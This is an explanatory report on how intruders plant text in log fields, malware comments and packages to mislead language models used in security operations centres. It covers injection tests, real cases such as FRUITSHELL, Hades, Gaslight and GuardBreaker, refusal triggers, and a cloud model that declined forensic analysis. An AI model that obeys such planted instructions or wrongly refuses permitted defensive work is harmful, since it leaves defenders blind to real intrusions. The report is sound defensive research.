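# How likely intruders are to target the language models that defend a network

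## What does it mean to target a defensive language model?

Organisations keep records, called telemetry, of what happens on their computers, such as who logged in, which programs started, and which pages a web server sent out and to whom. The team and systems that watch this telemetry make up a security operations centre (SOC). Software compares the telemetry with detection rules and raises an alert when something matches. Somebody then triages the alert, sorting it as harmless, suspicious or urgent. Language models now do part of this work by summarising logs, explaining what a suspicious program does and recommending a response. A model used this way is a defensive language model, whether it works alone or as part of an agent (a model that can call tools and take several steps by itself).

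To target a defensive language model is to plant text in the material it reads, in the hope of changing what it concludes or does. The adversary writes some of that material. A web server records the address a visitor requests as typed, and a malicious file contains whatever its author put there. The attacker doesn't need to break into the model. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an attacker who has no SOC credentials and cannot see the model's instructions or alter its parameters. That attacker can still choose a filename, an email header or the wording of a web page that the model will later read.

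### One alert, from log record to decision

Suppose an outsider tries passwords against a company server that accepts logins over SSH, the usual protocol for administering machines remotely. The server logs each failure with the time, its own name, a process number, the network address behind the attempt and the account name the outsider tried. The server supplies most of this text, but the outsider chooses the account name and can type a sentence there instead. An attacker-controlled field is any part of a record whose text the intruder chooses.

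The failures match a detection rule, and the rule raises an alert. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes what can happen next on Google's security platform, for example. The agent handles many kinds of logs, including SSH logs, and by default starts five minutes after the alert so that late records can arrive. It makes an initial assessment and stops there if the risk looks low. Otherwise it looks up addresses and files in threat-intelligence databases, searches for related events, works out which program started which, and explains command lines in plain language. All this takes about a minute on average. The agent then gives a verdict of "true positive" or "false positive" (an alert about something harmless), a confidence level and a written summary.

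A playbook, the SOC's scripted procedure for responding, can turn the verdict directly into action. In an example from Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a true positive leads to steps such as isolating the computer or blocking the user. A high-confidence false positive closes the alert, while a low- or medium-confidence one goes to an analyst. Text that an outsider typed at a login prompt can therefore be in the same input as the question whose answer decides whether a person reviews the alert.

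| What the model receives in this example | Who determines the text |
|---|---|
| Instructions for judging the alert | The vendor and the SOC |
| Name of the alert | The detection rule |
| Time, server name, process number | The server |
| Source address | The network connection; the intruder can connect from another machine but cannot write a sentence here |
| Attempted account name | The intruder, freely |
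| Outside reports about the address | Third parties, and the intruder wherever the intruder owns the page or domain |

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes tests in which a consultant at that security company planted instructions in three kinds of record: a web request, a failed SSH login and a failed Windows logon. (A SIEM, for security information and event management, is the system that collects a SOC's logs.) The consultant had read that a Windows account name could hold only 20 characters, but Windows logged 120 in the name and another 120 in the domain field, which leaves ample room for instructions. The planted text told the model to attribute the event to a different address, and the model's summary did so in all three cases. For the Windows record, the model also recommended that the analyst investigate the wrong address. The model was given single records,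 with a very short prompt and no second source to consult. The tests show that the fields have room for instructions, but a product that also checks other evidence is a harder target.

Besides usernames, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists browser identifiers, web addresses, request bodies and the domain names a computer looks up as places where an intruder can plant text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of objects in cloud storage. A SOC cannot simply discard these fields, because they are often the evidence. For example, a web address that contains planted text may also contain an attack on the site's database, which an analyst needs to see. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, the intruder needs no extra effort to deliver the text, because the defender's own logging brings it in.

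### Why the model cannot reliably ignore planted text

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction instead of as data. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker leaves the text where the model will come across it, such as in a log or file, instead of addressing the model directly.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program marks which part is the command and which part is data, and the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security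 Centre. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and the analyst's question and the intruder's username are both part of that text. David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

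Developers do try to mark the boundary by labelling each stretch of input as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and by training models to use information from tool output but not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. They used identical passages under every label, so that only the label differed. When they then labelled text in the style of a user's message as tool output, the style outweighed the label, and across four models the classifiers still assigned the text to the user with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent.

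In a SOC, a log field that sounds like an instruction from a colleague may therefore carry some of a colleague's authority. Models do reject many familiar attacks, but Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorization of known patterns, which new wording can evade. They tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to later work, so the result does not establish how the strongest current systems behave. It also does not imply that planted text usually succeeds. A model may ignore nearly all of it, but nobody can guarantee that it will ignore any given piece.

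### Models that read files, models that read alerts and models that act

Some defensive models read suspicious files. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, receives more than two million samples a day, too many for people to analyze by hand. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how its Code Insight system handles compiled Apple programs, which can be too large to give to a model whole. Other software first extracts the program's entry points, the outside functions it uses, relevant strings of text and summaries of selected functions. The model sees only this digest and writes its assessment in one pass. The software that selects a model's input, writes its instructions and acts on its output is called the harness. In this system, whether text planted in a file reaches the model depends largely on the harness. A sentence planted in a compiled program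 reaches the model only if the extraction step selects it, whereas a comment in a short script is readily visible.

A model that reads files may have little besides the file itself to judge by. When Quintero and colleagues ran Code Insight on 9,981 new Apple programs in October 2025, they withheld antivirus results and all other context, so the model based every verdict on material supplied by the program's author. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, uses the term AI-analysis evasion for malware that exploits this dependence by carrying natural-language text meant to influence automated analysis.

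Models that read logs and alerts usually have more evidence to compare, including records that the intruder did not write. Google's triage agent, for example, can compare a username with the reputation of the address it came from, and a sentence in the username doesn't change that reputation. But these models are also closer to the decision about what happens to an alert. Microsoft offers an alert triage agent that itself resolves the alerts it judges to be false positives and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. It first handled phishing emails that employees reported, and Microsoft has since extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts.

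Other agents can change the network they protect, for example by cutting a computer off or disabling an account, and the harm they can do depends heavily on the permissions their owners gave them. The line between reading and acting is blurry, because closing an alert is itself an action. Microsoft's triage agent needs permission to manage alerts, which is enough to take an incident off an analyst's list. Vendors promise human control over more serious steps. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* describes analysts keeping charge of critical, high-impact actions while AI automates other decisions. Designers can also set limits in ordinary code. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) puts a policy engine between the model and the controls, so that even a model under an intruder's influence can request only what the policy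 allows.

### What the intruder wants from the model

The simplest aim is to make the model treat an attack as harmless, with or without an explicit label. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an attack on a SOC assistant as successful if the assistant rates a serious incident below the threshold for escalation, recommends closing it, or leaves signs of compromise out of the analyst's summary. A defender who checks only for wrong labels will miss such an omission, even though every statement in the summary may be true. In a variation shown by LevelBlue's Windows example, the model reports an attack but blames the wrong machine, so the analyst spends time investigating that machine.

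An intruder may instead want the analysis to stop. Developers train models to decline certain subjects, such as help with weapons. A refusal trigger exploits that training by planting text on a forbidden subject so that the model stops before it reaches the malicious part. *GuardBreaker*, from the security company ESET, describes a script with such a comment and several other ways to stall a model. Long repetition can fill the amount of text that a model can take in at once. A model may receive only part of an oddly structured file. An agent might also follow a path that requires human approval, which delays the defender. Models sometimes refuse even without a planted trigger. During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, declined to analyse forensic data. Cisco Talos' *the story behind the intelligence* cites this case as a "safety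 penalty" on defenders.

How much a refusal helps the intruder depends on the harness. Google's playbooks let a SOC choose whether the playbook halts or skips the agent and continues when the agent cannot process its input. If a refusal counts as such a failure, either setting could be safe or dangerous, depending on which steps come next and whether anyone notices the missing output. ESET advises treating missing output as a reason for further checks.

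The most ambitious aim is to misuse the agent's own permissions. An intruder might get an agent that can isolate computers to isolate a healthy one, or get an agent that can block users to lock out the administrator who is trying to respond. ESET raises a related possibility for file analysis, where an attacker hijacks an agent's call to an outside unpacking tool and uses it to run malware. A model that only returns a written opinion can't be misused in these ways. The abstract of *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by John Seymour of Salesforce for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, groups the intruder's options similarly, into steering an agent's conclusions, preventing it from reaching any, and turning its tools against the network.

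### Trying, reaching the model and changing the outcome

Public debate about this danger often merges three probabilities: that an intruder tries at all, that the planted text reaches a model, and that it then changes the outcome. Multiplied together, they give the chance that planted text alters the course of an intrusion:

P(tries) × P(reaches a model, given a try) × P(changes the outcome, given that it reaches one)

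Suppose, using invented figures, that one intrusion in twenty carries planted text, a model reads half of those texts, and one reading in ten leads to a wrong decision. Planted text then causes a wrong decision in one intrusion in 400. One commentator could truthfully report that intruders are already doing this, and another that it works a tenth of the time, but a SOC that heard only one of them would badly misjudge its exposure. The following sections therefore treat separately how often text is planted, how often a model reads it, and how often a reading leads to a wrong decision.

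Many things can keep the text from reaching a model. The SOC may not use one, or the harness may drop the field that contains the text. Google's triage agent examines only supported kinds of log by default, customers can narrow its scope further, and it does not automatically analyse alerts beyond its usage limit. If no rule fires, the text may remain unread in storage, though in that case the intruder has already escaped notice.

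An intruder may also mislead the model and gain nothing, because an analyst reopens the case or a rule forbids the model to lower a severity rating. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model that an attacker can sway and a triage process that fails as a result. Their proposed test first runs the alert without planted text, to confirm that the model escalates it, and then repeats the alert many times with the text added. Without the first run, an ordinary mistake by the model could be counted as the attacker's success.

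Most experiments measure only part of this chain. Pandey and Bhujang inserted text into synthetic logs and passed them straight to a model, so their results cover only what happens after the text reaches a model. Seymour's project follows text through a real company's pipeline and tests separately whether it reaches an agent and whether it steers one. Neither design can measure how many intruders will plant text. That depends on what intruders believe about the other two probabilities, and Fetterman takes planted text in malware as a sign that its operators expect a model to be reading. Intruders may misjudge any particular network, planting text where no model will see it or leaving it out where it would have worked.

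## What attempts have been seen so far?

Since 2025, attackers have been planting text in malware for defensive language models to read. In the largest published count, Fetterman of Talos reports 84 distinct files collected from January 2025 through July 2026. They belong to four families (groups of files that analysts judge to be versions of the same malware), which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. One author can produce dozens of files in an afternoon, so the 84 may be the work of only a few people.

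Fetterman treats FRUITSHELL as the first malware of this kind. It is a simple script in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Its author disguised the code by naming variables after fruit, and put a two-line comment addressed to AI models at the top. According to the comment, the script only does harmless arithmetic and nobody needs to analyse it, but the script contains no such arithmetic. A computer skips comments when it runs a script, so the comment can affect only a reader. Google's threat-intelligence group has reported FRUITSHELL in active use.

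In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found exact copies of its comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL, and they range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos tracks as ROZESHELL. Fetterman links to a copy of FRUITSHELL in a public GitHub repository, so these actors could have copied the comment without contacting its author. The copying suggests that the idea appeals to people, but it isn't evidence that the comment works, since anyone can paste two lines without knowing whether they will fool a model. The comment has also spread slowly, at fewer than one known copy a month, though that count leaves out reworded versions.

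### From a prototype to state-linked groups

Security companies have described four other cases in detail. None of them reports that the planted text worked.

| Case | Made public | Who planted the text | Whom the malware attacked | What the text was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | June 2025 | Unknown | No known victim | Making a model report that it found no malware |
| Hades | June 2026 | TeamPCP, or someone using its code | Programmers who install Python packages | Making a model report the package as clean, or refuse to read it |
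| macOS.Gaslight | June 2026 | A group aligned with North Korea | Mac users; no victim named | Making an agent abandon, shorten or refuse its analysis |
| GuardBreaker | August 2026 | UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group | A target in Ukraine | Making a model refuse before it reached the malicious code |

An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded Skynet to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes what looks like a trial run or a part of something larger. The program collects sensitive files, including a private key for logging in to other machines, but prints them to its own output instead of sending them to anyone. Its developer still made some effort to hide it, encrypting most of its text and having it check for signs of a virtual machine, where analysts often run suspicious files.

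The text planted in Skynet's code is meant to make the model ignore its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has detected nothing. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The test covered only one clumsily written text and two models from the spring of 2025, so it shows little about attempts other than Skynet. Check Point Research could only guess at the motive, and suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

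Hades is part of a much larger operation. Since September 2025, attackers have been spreading a family of malware called Shai-Hulud through packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). The malware steals passwords and access keys from programmers' machines. Many versions then use them to publish infected releases of packages that the victim maintains, which infect more programmers. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) compares seven waves of the campaign and lists text aimed at language-model scanners only in the last, on 8 June 2026. If that comparison is right, the attackers spread the malware for nine months without using such text.

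The Hacker News (2026) names seven packages in the group that carried the text, most of them tools for computational biology. StepSecurity (2026) found the text at the start of the main script, ahead of the disguised code, with an instruction to ignore what followed and report the package as clean. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, adds in *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) that the script in one of the seven also contained a refusal trigger about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The two aims conflict, because a model that refuses to read a file will not report it as clean. Whoever wrote the script seems to have been trying everything that might work on some scanner, rather than targeting a particular one.

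It is less clear who was behind Hades. Zscaler ThreatLabz links the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence. But on 12 May 2026, TeamPCP published the malware's complete source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and announced a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. GitHub soon removed the code, but Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that other users had already copied it. OSV still attributes Hades to TeamPCP, while Zscaler is less certain who wrote anything that appeared after 12 May.

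The leaked code may have contained an earlier attempt. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) mentions a string in that code that was intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the malware. Zscaler ThreatLabz's comparison shows no such attempt before June. The string may have been in the source code but not in the packages that the attackers released, or the comparison may have missed it. People who reuse the code may now copy the string without having thought about defensive models.

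Hades also planted instructions in the settings files of 14 AI systems, mostly coding assistants, so that the malware would start when a programmer opened an infected project. These instructions use the victim's own tools to run the malware. They don't try to mislead a defensive model, so counting them as attempts to do so would exaggerate how often intruders target defenders. ESET describes a separate incident that does count, in which an npm package's author repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to fill a model's input.

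Gaslight is the most elaborate of the four cases. It gives its operator control of a Mac and can steal browser data, command histories and the file in which macOS keeps saved passwords. Its author also embedded 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. The markers around them imitate those that a harness might use to separate its instructions from the file under analysis. An agent that took the messages as real would conclude that its session was failing and might abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS contrasts this with earlier attempts, which relied on a single block of text. Whoever wrote the messages knew something about how harnesses are built, although SentinelLABS doesn't match the markers to any product.

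SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight to North Korean interests with high confidence, mainly because Apple's built-in malware scanner detects it under a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. There is less evidence about its use. The file reached VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and SentinelLABS had only the file, without the settings an operator would supply when running it. In late June, none of VirusTotal's static engines, which check a file without running it, flagged the program as malicious. The fake messages probably didn't cause this, because their author aimed them at language models.

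GuardBreaker has the clearest connection to a real target. ESET found the comment in a script that UAC-0099 used early in an attack in Ukraine to install a program that only this group uses. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, adds that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations. Researchers have previously seen the group break into networks and pass confirmed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether well-known analysis tools were running on the machine, so a comment aimed at a model fits its habit of looking out for analysts.

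About 15 months separate the upload of Skynet from the first reports of GuardBreaker. The main change over that time is in who uses planted text, with the known users coming to include a large credential-theft campaign and two state-linked groups. Both groups have real operations to protect and thought planted text worth including, although the public evidence for each is a single piece of malware and does not show whether either uses such text routinely. The text itself has not steadily improved, since GuardBreaker's single comment is much cruder than Gaslight's messages. Planted text also may not have started with a prototype. Check Point Research described Skynet as the first attempt, but Fetterman now considers the first to be FRUITSHELL, which attackers have actually used.

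### How rare planted text is among malware

Talos's 84 samples over 19 months come to about 4.4 a month. For comparison, slides published by Cisco Talos (2025) put the number of malicious files that its antivirus finds at 85,000 a day. At that rate it would have found about 49 million over the same 19 months:

85,000 files a day × 577 days ≈ 49 million files

49 million ÷ 84 ≈ 580,000

That is one known sample with planted text for every 580,000 malicious files. The slides also include a figure of 95 million malware samples blocked each month. Using it would make the share even smaller, but it probably counts the same file again each time it appears at another customer.

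The ratio is only a rough indication of scale, because Talos collected the two numbers in different ways. It found the 84 samples by searching for AI-related text and then classified them into families, and some may never have reached a Cisco customer. The 85,000 files are whatever the antivirus came across, and they may not have been checked for planted text. The slides also describe these files as "found" each day, not as new, so the total may include repeats. The calculation also applies a 2025 figure to the first seven months of 2026.

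Correcting for these differences might change the estimate a lot, but probably not enough to make planted text common. Even if Talos had missed 99 of every 100 samples that contained it, the share would be about one in 5,800.

A count of intrusions would be more useful to a SOC than a count of files. Malware authors can automatically generate many slightly different files that don't represent separate decisions to attack anyone. These inflate the total number of files, and can also inflate the number with planted text. SecurityWeek reports 471 malicious artifacts across npm and PyPI in the wider campaign around Hades. Only some of them carried planted text, but 85 would exceed Talos's entire count of 84. None of Talos's four family names matches Hades, Gaslight or GuardBreaker, but companies often give the same malware different names, so adding these cases to Talos's count might count some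 files twice.

Sophos (2026) comes closer to counting intrusions. The company reviewed 12 months of cases, ending in June 2026, from a service in which its analysts watch customers' networks. It confirmed adversarial use of AI in 34 of the 86 cases tagged for AI involvement, and its analysts identified four more. At most 38 cases could therefore have involved planted text, and probably far fewer did, because the category also covers attackers who build malware with a coding agent or set up fake websites for AI products. This limit applies only to what the analysts recognised. If planted text went unnoticed in an ordinary-looking intrusion, nobody would have tagged the case for AI.

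An average over all malware may also mislead a particular organisation. An energy company in Ukraine faces a threat from UAC-0099, which has already used planted text. The millions of mass-produced files without such text do little to lower that company's risk. The low average is a better guide for an organisation that mostly meets mass-produced malware.

### What the record misses and what it overcounts

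How Talos searches affects what it finds. In September 2026, Talos released CAIRN, a toolkit for finding malware that uses or targets AI. CAIRN searches information that others have already extracted from each file, such as readable text, behaviour in a test environment and antivirus labels, and never downloads the malware itself (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). One of its filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

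FRUITSHELL's comment is easy to find this way because it names its intended readers. GuardBreaker's comment is harder to find because it is only a request for help with a weapon and mentions no AI system. Such a filter might also miss Gaslight's fake error messages. Other filters may catch some of these files for other reasons, but in general the search is more likely to find planted text when its purpose is stated openly. If someone disguised planted text as an ordinary programmer's note, the file could easily be missing from the 84.

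Successful attempts may be missing as well. When a scanner wrongly clears a file, people have little reason to open it, and the detailed cases are public only because an analyst read the file. This bias is weaker in Talos's count because Talos's filters select files by the text they contain, whether or not that text ever misled a model. The count still excludes files outside the collections Talos can search.

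The lack of a reported success is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Several security companies examined the Hades packages within days, but another organisation's scanner could have passed the same packages without its owners knowing. In Talos's own trials, the best techniques helped the attacker in about 35 per cent of runs, so it is plausible that some real attempts have worked.

Other errors inflate the count. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12 of them, or 3 per cent, had appeared on computers that the company protects. The rest were largely demonstrations by researchers, files that organisations had uploaded to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached. Some of the demonstrations contained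 settings that no working criminal would use, such as a ransom address from which nobody could collect the money.

Applying the same share to Talos's 84 samples would mean that only two or three reached a computer in use, which is too low an estimate, or at least too precise. Unit 42 gathered a much broader collection, including malware that merely had "ChatGPT" in its filename. Its records of protected computers also stop in June 2025, a year before Hades and Gaslight became public. Among the 12 samples that appeared in those records, Unit 42 describes ransomware, a fake recipe application and several other programs, but no text aimed at a defensive model.

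The broader warning still applies to the Talos count. A security team testing its own scanner may well paste FRUITSHELL's comment into a harmless or partly harmless script, and the result can look much like a criminal's. Fetterman calls the people behind the nine copies distinct actors and independent adopters, terms that would fit testers as well as criminals. Talos's description of the Beers with Talos podcast episode *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing* also presents AI-integrated malware as something adversaries are trying out, and adds that establishing whether any of it works "takes rather more investigation".

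These errors bias the count in opposite directions, and nobody has published the data that would show which is larger. They affect the attribution of individual cases much less. A missed sample or a stray test file would change the figure of 4.4 a month, but not ESET's finding that UAC-0099 planted text in malware it used against a target in Ukraine.

### Files and packages, but no confirmed case in a log

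All the cases described so far involve a file or a software package. None of the reports reviewed here describes a confirmed criminal attempt to mislead a model through a log field. The evidence for that route comes from researchers' tests, such as those by LevelBlue and by Pandey and Bhujang.

Part of the explanation may be that intruders really do prefer files. An intruder who publishes a malicious package on a public registry can expect several security companies to scan it soon afterwards, some of them with a language model. A sentence typed into a login prompt reaches only one organisation, which may not use a model at all.

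But files are also much easier for outsiders to study. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, where researchers at many companies can search across them, and infected packages sit in public registries until someone removes them. Logs usually stay inside the organisation that recorded them. They may contain personal data, and many organisations delete them after some months. Talos can search a worldwide collection of scripts for one comment and find nine copies, but no comparable public collection exists for failed logins. An intruder could have planted the same sentence in the logs of a hundred companies without anyone being able to connect them.

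An analyst who did notice such a sentence might not report it either. Automated tools constantly send odd usernames and malformed web requests to servers on the internet, and an instruction among them could come from a criminal, a researcher or someone merely curious. A file usually gives more evidence of intent, because the planted text sits beside the malicious code it is meant to protect. The public record therefore supports a much firmer conclusion about files, where attempts are real but apparently rare, than about logs, where attempts could be absent or merely unnoticed.

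## What does an intruder gain by trying?

Anyone can paste a comment into a script in seconds, yet only a tiny share of known malware carries text aimed at a defensive model. Many intruders may simply expect too little from it. An attempt pays when

q × s × G > d × L + c

where

- q is the chance that a model reads the text and its verdict decides the case;
- s is the chance that the text steers the model;
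- G is what the intruder gains from being missed;
- d is the chance that the text exposes an intrusion that would otherwise have gone unnoticed;
- L is what the intruder loses in that event;
- c is the cost of adding the text.

As an illustration, suppose that q is 0.3 and s is 0.35, about the rate at which the best techniques worked in Talos's trials. Suppose also that exposure would cost the intruder as much as being missed is worth (G = L) and that adding the text costs almost nothing. G and L then cancel out:

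d < 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105

The attempt is worthwhile only if the text has less than a 10.5 per cent chance of exposing the intruder. If q is 0.05, the limit falls to 1.75 per cent.

The limit also depends heavily on what the intruder has to lose. If the loss from exposure is ten times the gain from success, the limit falls from 10.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain, the limit rises above 100 per cent, so the attempt is worthwhile even if the text always reveals the intrusion.

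An intruder also gains nothing from planted text when the model would have missed the attack anyway. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of triage agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs, and no text had been planted to mislead them, but they still missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. If planted text steers the model in 35 per cent of the attacks it would otherwise catch, and the model already misses 40 per cent of attacks, the limit in the first example drops from 10.5 to about 6.3 per cent.

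Tsegai and colleagues then built a better agent, which must gather stronger evidence before it dismisses an alert. It missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, which would put the limit back above 10 per cent. A more accurate model therefore gives intruders more reason to plant text, unless it is also harder to steer. The exact miss rates may not apply to other attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning.

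### How often a model's verdict decides the case

Estimates of how many SOCs use AI range from a quarter to nearly all, mostly because surveyors ask different questions. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) reports that 94 per cent use AI in some capacity, but only 35 per cent use it for triage. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports a similar gap among 444 respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 79 per cent use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent have made them a defined part of the SOC's work. In many of the other SOCs that use AI, analysts consult a chatbot on their own initiative, and an intruder can't count on one of them pasting in the right log record.

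Two more surveys give figures close to the lower ones from Torq and Crowley. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) found that 40 per cent of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC, and another 56 per cent are testing or evaluating it. In a Dropzone AI survey described in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), 39 per cent of respondents use it in full production. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a lower figure for agents from the security company Flashpoint, which found that 25 per cent of teams actively use them and 20 per cent are running a pilot.

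Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is the outlier, with 67 per cent of respondents using agentic AI, though Darktrace suspects that some misidentify the kinds of AI they have. Torq, Dropzone AI, Darktrace and Kohgadai's employer, Prophet Security, all sell AI products for SOCs, so their customers and contacts may be keener on AI than most. A reasonable estimate is that a third to two-fifths of SOCs regularly use AI to help sort alerts, though some of that AI will be older machine learning that doesn't read text as a language model does.

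None of these surveyors reports how many SOCs let a model close an alert without a person. Kohgadai comes closest, finding that 57 per cent of AI users require a human to review every verdict before an alert is closed. At most, then, the other 43 per cent of users, or about 17 per cent of all respondents, let a model close an alert alone. The true share is probably lower, because some of those SOCs may still review most verdicts.

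Human review doesn't reduce q to zero. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw verdicts and reasons from Microsoft's phishing triage agent, and a control group did not. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, created mistakes by giving malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdicts missed 46 per cent of these emails, against 17 per cent in the control group.

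An intruder's gain is better measured against cases where the agent gets the verdict right. Analysts who saw a correct "malicious" verdict missed only 12 per cent of the emails. Changing the agent's verdict to "not malicious" therefore raised the miss rate by 34 percentage points, even with a professional checking every email. This estimate rests on only ten altered emails, and Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95 per cent correct. Analysts who trusted their agent less might catch more.

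These figures allow a rough upper estimate of q for an intruder who picks SOCs at random:

q ≈ 0.40 × (0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.34) ≈ 0.25

The 0.40 is the share of SOCs that run AI. In the bracketed terms, the model's verdict decides every case where review is optional and about a third of cases where it is compulsory. The estimate is high because it assumes that the model reads every planted text and that nobody checks a verdict unless the rules require it.

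Counting only the SOCs that hand nearly all their work to AI gives a much lower estimate. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78 per cent of practitioners use AI in their security work. Of those users, 7 per cent, or about 5 per cent of all respondents, call their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it runs with very little oversight. The values of 0.3 and 0.05 in the worked example are therefore roughly the top and bottom of a plausible range. An intruder who knows that a particular target lets its model close alerts can use a value near 1, which raises the limit on d to 35 per cent.

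The average is also likely to rise. Bromiley reports that use of AI in security grew from 50 to 78 per cent in a year, and Bono's trial suggests why SOCs might drop the human review. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and 83 per cent of that improvement came from not reading the emails that the agent had judged harmless. Bono recommends leaving those emails to the agent, partly because analysts who look at them tend to agree with it. That is sensible when the agent's mistakes are accidental, but the trial didn't include senders who deliberately tried to cause them.

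### How authority raises the stakes

Kohgadai also asked AI users what they allow the model to do. The table's right-hand column gives examples of what an intruder could gain at each level. These are only illustrative, because Kohgadai doesn't define low and medium risk.

| What the SOC allows | Share of AI users | What misleading the model could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% | A summary that leaves out the important evidence |
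| Recommending actions that a person carries out | 44% | An analyst sent to investigate the wrong computer |
| Carrying out low-risk actions | 30% | A block on an innocent network address |
| Carrying out medium-risk actions as well | 13% | An administrator locked out during an attack |
| Acting with no supervision | 0% | Any of these, with nobody watching for mistakes |

At the first two levels, a person still has to make the mistake the intruder wants. Once the model can act, the mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at the case, and the intruder can gain more than avoiding detection. If the intruder wants to lock out an administrator, for example, G is the value of the disruption, and the intruder may care little about staying hidden.

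About 17 per cent of all Kohgadai's respondents let AI carry out at least some actions by itself. Darktrace found a similar share, 14 per cent, and another 70 per cent let AI act only after a human approves. Among chief information security officers, 18 per cent told Darktrace that their AI could act independently, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. If the analysts know better how the tools are set up, the real share may be closer to 10 per cent.

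These figures understate models' authority to close alerts, which matters most to an intruder trying to hide, because organisations tend to think of blocking and isolating as the dangerous steps. Employees complain when a security tool wrongly cuts off their computers, but not when it wrongly closes an alert. A SOC can therefore forbid its model to isolate any computer and still let it close an alert about a real attack. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review. Their five agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, and four of them retrieved fewer records before closing.

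An intruder can also gain by making an attack seem less severe. Torq found that 72 per cent of security leaders are comfortable with AI acting autonomously on incidents of medium severity or below, though only 37 per cent use AI to contain attacks. Where a SOC sets such a limit, an intruder only needs the model to rate a serious attack as medium, not harmless, to keep it away from the people who would otherwise have handled it.

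### What being missed is worth

An intrusion usually involves several steps, and each may raise an alert. *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) calls this the defender's main advantage, because the attacker has to evade detection at every step while the defender needs to notice only once. Hiding one alert may therefore be worth much less than the whole intrusion. If an intruder expects to set off five alerts, each with an independent one-in-two chance of leading to discovery, the chance of getting through is 1 in 32. Planted text that reliably hides one alert doubles that chance to 1 in 16, but the expected gain is only about 3 per cent of the value of a completed intrusion.

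The intruder's gain, G, is larger when one verdict decides more. If a package scanner clears a malicious file, there may be no other check before a programmer installs it. An agent that groups related alerts into a single case may close them all at once, although it then has more evidence to weigh against the text the intruder planted.

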